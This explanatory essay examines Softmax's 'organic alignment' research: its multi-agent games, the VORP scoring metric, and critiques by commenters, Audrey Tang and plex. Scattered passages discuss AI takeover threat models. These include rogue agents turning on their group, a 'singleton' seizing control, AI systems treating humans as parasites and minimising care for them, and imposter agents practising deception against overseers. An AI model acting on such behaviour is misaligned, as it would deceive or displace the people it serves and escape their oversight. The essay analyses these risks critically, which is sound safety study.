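Leaving the sharing to the agents creates a different difficulty, because an agent may stop helping once it becomes so capable that it gains little from returned favours. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the helper loses 3 units and the other agent gains 10. They share no rewards, but the other agent returns a favour worth 10 with probability p. Helping is then worthwhile whenever 10p is greater than 3, so two agents that often return favours can cooperate as reliably as close kin. But if the helper becomes so capable that the returned favour is worth only 2 units to it, helping is no longer worthwhile even when p is 1, whereas it still would be with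 a kinship of 0.7.

For organic alignment to be safe, agents must come to value the group for its own sake, not just for what it gives them. A critic on the forum LessWrong raised this issue after the launch and saw no clear reason to expect Softmax's method to instil cooperative values more deeply than ordinary training does.

Early evidence from the company's simulations is inconclusive. In *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a researcher whose work Softmax had funded wrote that the company's small agents tended to discover stable roles in their simulated worlds. The post gives no measurements, and agents could settle into such roles simply because each benefits from its own. Softmax has since opened its environments to people and their coding agents, who compete and cooperate in the multiplayer games of Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat*.

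### Cancer and coups

In the comments on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a reader who wanted AI systems that follow a specification precisely and accept correction could not see how Softmax's simulations would produce them. Someone replying on Softmax's behalf agreed that they would not. The respondent argued that any fixed specification of goodness is only a model of goodness and will fail in situations far from those its writers had in mind, and that an AI that simply obeys will eventually receive a bad order or misread a good one. In the respondent's view, the only stable solution is an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to care about it.

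But an AI would have to learn this care in training, and what it learns might also fail in unfamiliar situations. The reader replied that an AI might endorse its own values on reflection and still follow a specification and accept correction, so there may be no need to choose.

Another commenter pointed out that organic alignment among humans has also produced Stalin and Mao, and worried that AI systems might align well with each other and come to see people as parasites on the group. The second objection is especially serious for Softmax because its plan is for agents to learn to align with each other first and with humans only later. By then, the agents could already have a group that works well and doesn't need people.

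Shear discussed the risk of failure with the LessWrong critic on Twitter. He said that when agents are in a "shared attractor basin", becoming smarter helps them stay aligned. (An attractor basin is like a bowl in which a marble rolls back to the bottom after a small push.) But every agent has to align itself continually, and any step can go wrong. He compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups.

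The critic asked whether such a basin would be stable if attackers had a large advantage over defenders. Shear answered that a body needs both cells that are good at staying aligned and an immune system for when they fail. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so an AI that tries to become a "singleton", a single agent in control of everything, has already turned cancerous. The critic replied that if attackers had too great an advantage, the immune system would offer little protection and give a false sense of security.

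Shear's definition can be used to identify a dangerous agent but not to stop it. Suppose a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of turning against the group on any given day. On average one will do so every day, and the others have to contain it before it does serious harm. That may be manageable if a rogue agent can only steal some energy in a grid world. If one could release a deadly virus, even a group with a very good immune system might eventually fail to contain it. A species can survive the deaths of many animals from cancer, but there is only one human civilisation, and a single failure could destroy it.

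## Bloomin's role and published work at Softmax

For most of Softmax's first year and a half, Shear was the public voice of organic alignment, in which individuals come to share the goal of a larger group. Softmax's *Media* page lists five talks and interviews from July 2025 to January 2026, and none of the entries names Bloomin. In October 2026 he and Shear published two essays, the first pieces in the company's index of writing to carry Bloomin's name.

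Softmax lists Bloomin as "Founder" and Shear as "CEO & Founder". Its team page describes Bloomin's earlier career but not his present duties. Other people do some of the work that would suit him. André von Houck works on the game engine, as Bloomin once did for Neural MMO, and Aaron Landy works on research infrastructure. Bloomin may direct or share in this work, but the team page doesn't credit him with any specific part of what Softmax has built.

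### The October 2026 essays

Bloomin's name comes first on the essays *Origins of Trust* and *The Field of AI Alignment*, though the order may just be alphabetical. According to the summary on Softmax's *Essays and research* page, *Origins of Trust* says that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and that there are two theories of where that trust comes from.

Neither theory appears in the summary. The contrast between hierarchical and organic alignment in Softmax's earlier writing suggests one possible pair. People might trust an AI system because they can control it, or because it shares their goals. This is a guess, and the essay may divide the question differently.

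The claim about every alignment plan is debatable. AI control researchers try to get useful work out of AI systems that may be working against them, for example by having a weaker model check what a stronger one does. This doesn't require trusting the stronger model, but it does require trusting the weaker one, and many supporters of AI control see it mainly as a way to gain time. So the claim may be right about where such plans end, even if they start without much trust.

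*The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches as of October 2026. According to its summary, it covers what each approach assumes, who works on and funds it, and where it is weakest. Bloomin and Shear have a stake in this comparison because they run a company that pursues one approach, so the same questions are worth asking about Softmax.

Softmax's main assumption, according to its team page, is that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with people are the kinds that stay aligned with each other. About two dozen people work there. David Langer, managing partner of Lionheart Ventures, one of Softmax's investors, is on the board. Softmax describes its supporters as a small group of individuals and organisations that share its goal of helping humanity through the transition to powerful AI.

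The assumption is probably the weakest point, given the worry in the comments on *Alignment first, intelligence later* that AI systems aligned with each other might see people as parasites. It matters both whether an agent can stay aligned with a group and which group it counts as its own.

### The Alignment League Benchmark

Softmax has tried to measure how well an agent can align with a group. Softmax's page *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a suite of games in which agents score points as a team. The games run on MettaGrid, an open-source simulator named after Bloomin's project. PyPI, a public library of Python software, describes MettaGrid as a fast, open-ended environment for multi-agent reinforcement learning.

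In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents called Cogs live on an asteroid and must produce and protect "hearts". They gather resources, manage their energy and run machines together, while a rogue swarm called the Clips takes over their facilities. "HEART" stands for "Holon Enabled Agent Replication Template", where a holon is a whole that is also part of a larger whole, like a cell in a body.

Cogs can communicate only by moving and showing small pictures, such as a heart or a pair of circling arrows, so they have to guess what their teammates are trying to do and make their own intentions easy to read. Bloomin's earlier grid world had degrees of kinship, but in Cogs vs Clips the whole team shares one score.

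A team's score alone doesn't show how much each member contributed. To estimate this, Softmax draws teams at random from a population of policies (the programs that choose an agent's actions) and checks which policies tend to be on high-scoring teams. Softmax's *CoGames* guide calls the resulting measure "value over replacement policy", or VORP, after a similar statistic in baseball. A policy's VORP is the average score of teams that include it minus the average score of teams made up only of other policies in the pool. If teams average 60 points with a policy and 52 without it, its VORP is +8.

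Suppose each policy i always adds a fixed amount aᵢ to its team's score, and the average policy in the pool adds ā. A team of n players that includes policy i then scores aᵢ + (n − 1)ā on average, and a team without it scores nā. In this simple case, VORP is the difference between what a policy adds and what the average member of its pool adds, aᵢ − ā, so the same policy gets a lower VORP among stronger players. This matters because new policies start in a qualifying pool, and those that score above a threshold move up to a competition pool.

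A policy's contribution also depends on how well it fits in with its teammates. If most of the pool uses a heart to mean "follow me" and a newcomer uses it to mean "I'm out of energy", the newcomer's teams may do badly even though its convention is just as sensible. This fit is part of what Softmax wants to measure. But VORP also rewards individual skill, so an excellent miner that ignores everyone else could still raise its team's score.

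The software includes two tests that would help separate skill from teamwork. In a "scrimmage", one policy controls every agent on the team. In a "pickup" game, it plays with policies from a pool. If a policy scores 90 in a scrimmage, but its pickup teams score only 55 when the pool's own teams average 60, it evidently plays well mainly with copies of itself.

Softmax believes that success in Cogs vs Clips requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. A high score would be weak evidence that an agent has this ability, because hand-written programs can enter too. The starter policy that Softmax invites newcomers to upload is a "scripted agent". A programmer who knows the game could write rules that make such an agent a useful teammate without giving it any model of other minds.

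A later version of the game, CogsGuard, makes the agents depend on each other more explicitly. Teams fight the Clips for control of junctions, and every agent gets reward at each step in proportion to the territory its team holds. There are four roles:

- Miners gather the resources that the others need.
- Aligners capture neutral junctions, at a cost of one heart and one unit of influence each.
- Scramblers spend a heart to disrupt an enemy junction, which opens the way for Aligners.
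- Scouts are the fourth role.

Agents on a team specialised only a little in Neural MMO. Softmax has written specialisation into the rules here, so agents only have to work out who should take which role. That makes cooperation easier to study, but it gives less evidence about whether agents can invent a division of labour for themselves.

In Bloomin's terms, teammates in these games have a kinship of 1, so the designers have already settled the question of values. Softmax acknowledges that this is only a start. It plans to add human players and harder games in which agents have to develop shared goals, coordinate between groups and eventually align around shared values. The benchmark's page reports no results so far.

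### Coworlds

By August 2026, Cogs vs Clips was one of 44 "Coworlds" in Softmax's *Observatory*, a listing of games in which AI agents compete. Softmax's *What is a Coworld?* page defines a Coworld as a game packaged to run in a league on the company's platform. The platform starts the game in one container (an isolated software environment) and each player in another. The players connect to the game and act until it ends. The platform then collects the results, a replay and the logs, which the builder of a player studies before changing the player and trying again.

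Anyone can write a Coworld and set its rules, while Softmax handles accounts, uploads and league schedules. The documentation draws on the Metta code repository, so the platform grew at least partly out of the same codebase as the earlier research.

The AI players in Softmax's games have changed more than the code. In mid-2025 Softmax was training small reinforcement learners. On its home page, it now invites people to pair with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, and improve it through competition. They can change the agent's prompts, skills or memory, compare Claude with Codex, or train their own model. Some Coworlds are designed for language models. In one, four models play Cards Against Humanity and take turns judging which answer is funniest.

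Several of the games reflect Bloomin's earlier interests, although the listing doesn't credit him with any of them. One Coworld is a version of Neural MMO 3, and he worked on the engine of its predecessor, Neural MMO 2.0. Eight agents gather resources, fight and learn professions in a world 512 squares wide. An agent's score depends on the lower of its combat and profession levels, so it can't win just by fighting. The score is also averaged over the agent's lives, which removes an incentive to die on purpose and start again.

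Other games are about economic and political institutions. In Cogherence, three to six language models convert resources into energy, which they use to bid on a single heart each turn. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single auction, the best strategy is therefore to bid what the heart is worth to you, since a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks losing a heart you could have bought for less than its worth. The models can make promises to each other but don't have to keep them. In Cogsul, agents elect a consul who taxes everyone and decides how to divide the money. Bloomin had considered auctions as a way to coordinate his "neural cells", and games like these could show how learning agents exploit such rules.

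It is hard to tell how many people take part. The figure of 44 counts games and overstates their variety, since five entries are versions of World of Warcraft and two have the same description of a paintball game. The home page's leaderboard, topped by "Rose & Astra" with 94.2 points, looks like an illustration, because the fourth-place pair, "Rob & Echo", is also the example in the page's instructions.

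Softmax says the skills agents learn in its leagues, including cooperation and negotiation, "carry into the real world", but it cites no test of this. Even if they do, the skills that win these games do not always make an AI system safe.

The documentation's main example, Softmax's *Crewrift*, shows the problem. It is an eight-player game in the style of Among Us. Six crewmates carry out tasks and vote on whom to throw out, while two imposters kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion. Crewmates practice detecting deception, which would be useful for overseeing AI systems, but imposters practice deceiving. An agent that often wins as an imposter has shown that it can mislead others who are looking for a liar.

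A related difficulty affects games that reward honesty in the long run. *BitWorld* is a collection of multi-agent games with a shared protocol that several Coworlds use. Its explicit design philosophy is that betrayal should help an agent in the short term but hinder its long-term success. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points a round while they cooperate. If one betrays the other, it gets 5 points that round, and each agent gets 1 point in every later round. After every round, the game continues with probability d. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 3/(1 − d) points and betraying immediately earns 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation earns more only when d is greater than 0.5.

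If d is 0.9, an agent that cares about its partner and one that cares only about points will both cooperate and get the same score. They behave differently when the selfish agent knows that a round is the last. The Coworld Zero Sum ends with such a round, in which the two members of the last surviving team turn on each other. This finale might show which agent was loyal, but the league would probably reward the selfish one.

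A league position is also weak evidence of how an agent would treat a human teammate. People in these leagues mostly build and coach the agents, and Paintbot, the game at the top of the August 2026 listing, is for AI bots only. Softmax's planned tests with human players would be more informative, especially if the humans were slower or less useful to the team than another bot.

### A meeting in Kyoto

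Audrey Tang, Weyl's co-author on *Plurality*, raised organic alignment in a published conversation with plex, a pseudonymous participant in online discussions of AI safety. They discussed whether cooperation between people and much more capable AI systems could last. Tang had just returned from Kyoto after meeting Shear and "Dave Bloomin" there and, it seems, discussing Metta with them. The meeting was probably around October 2025, when Kyoto hosted the ALife conference on artificial life, which Tang also mentions.

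Tang described their work as an attempt to get the agents in multi-agent systems to cooperate instead of each pursuing the outcome it considers best. The only technical detail Tang gives about Metta is that it works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning agents and their environments. At each step, the environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent returns an action. Researchers can therefore try existing learning algorithms in Metta without rewriting them. Tang doesn't report what Bloomin himself said.

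plex had only a rough idea of Shear's approach and didn't see how it could work. More capable agents can see further ahead, plex argued, and can use this to gain still more influence. People would gradually lose theirs. Tang's answer was symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a new one. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, were once free-living bacteria. Tang thought that this kind of union might be more stable than a partnership between separate agents, which one of them could come to dominate.

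plex replied that the larger agents would still be competing with one another. Those that spent less on their human parts would have more to spend on winning, so over time they would replace the others.

The same could happen in a league. Suppose a Cog has only enough energy either to mine ore worth 12 points to its team or to rescue a human teammate who would go on to earn the team 8. A policy that mines the ore would get a higher VORP than one that rescues the human. Softmax could add a 20-point penalty for losing a human. Agents would then learn to keep their human teammates alive, but not necessarily to let them do anything that matters.

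plex made a similar point about the spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which are run by vastly intelligent Minds. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, Minds competing for power would comply as cheaply as they could. plex thought the danger was avoidable only if the most powerful agents agreed on values to protect and acted together against any that broke the agreement. Tang accepted that a community that looks after its members can lose to an outsider that spends nothing on care, if nobody is able to punish the outsider.
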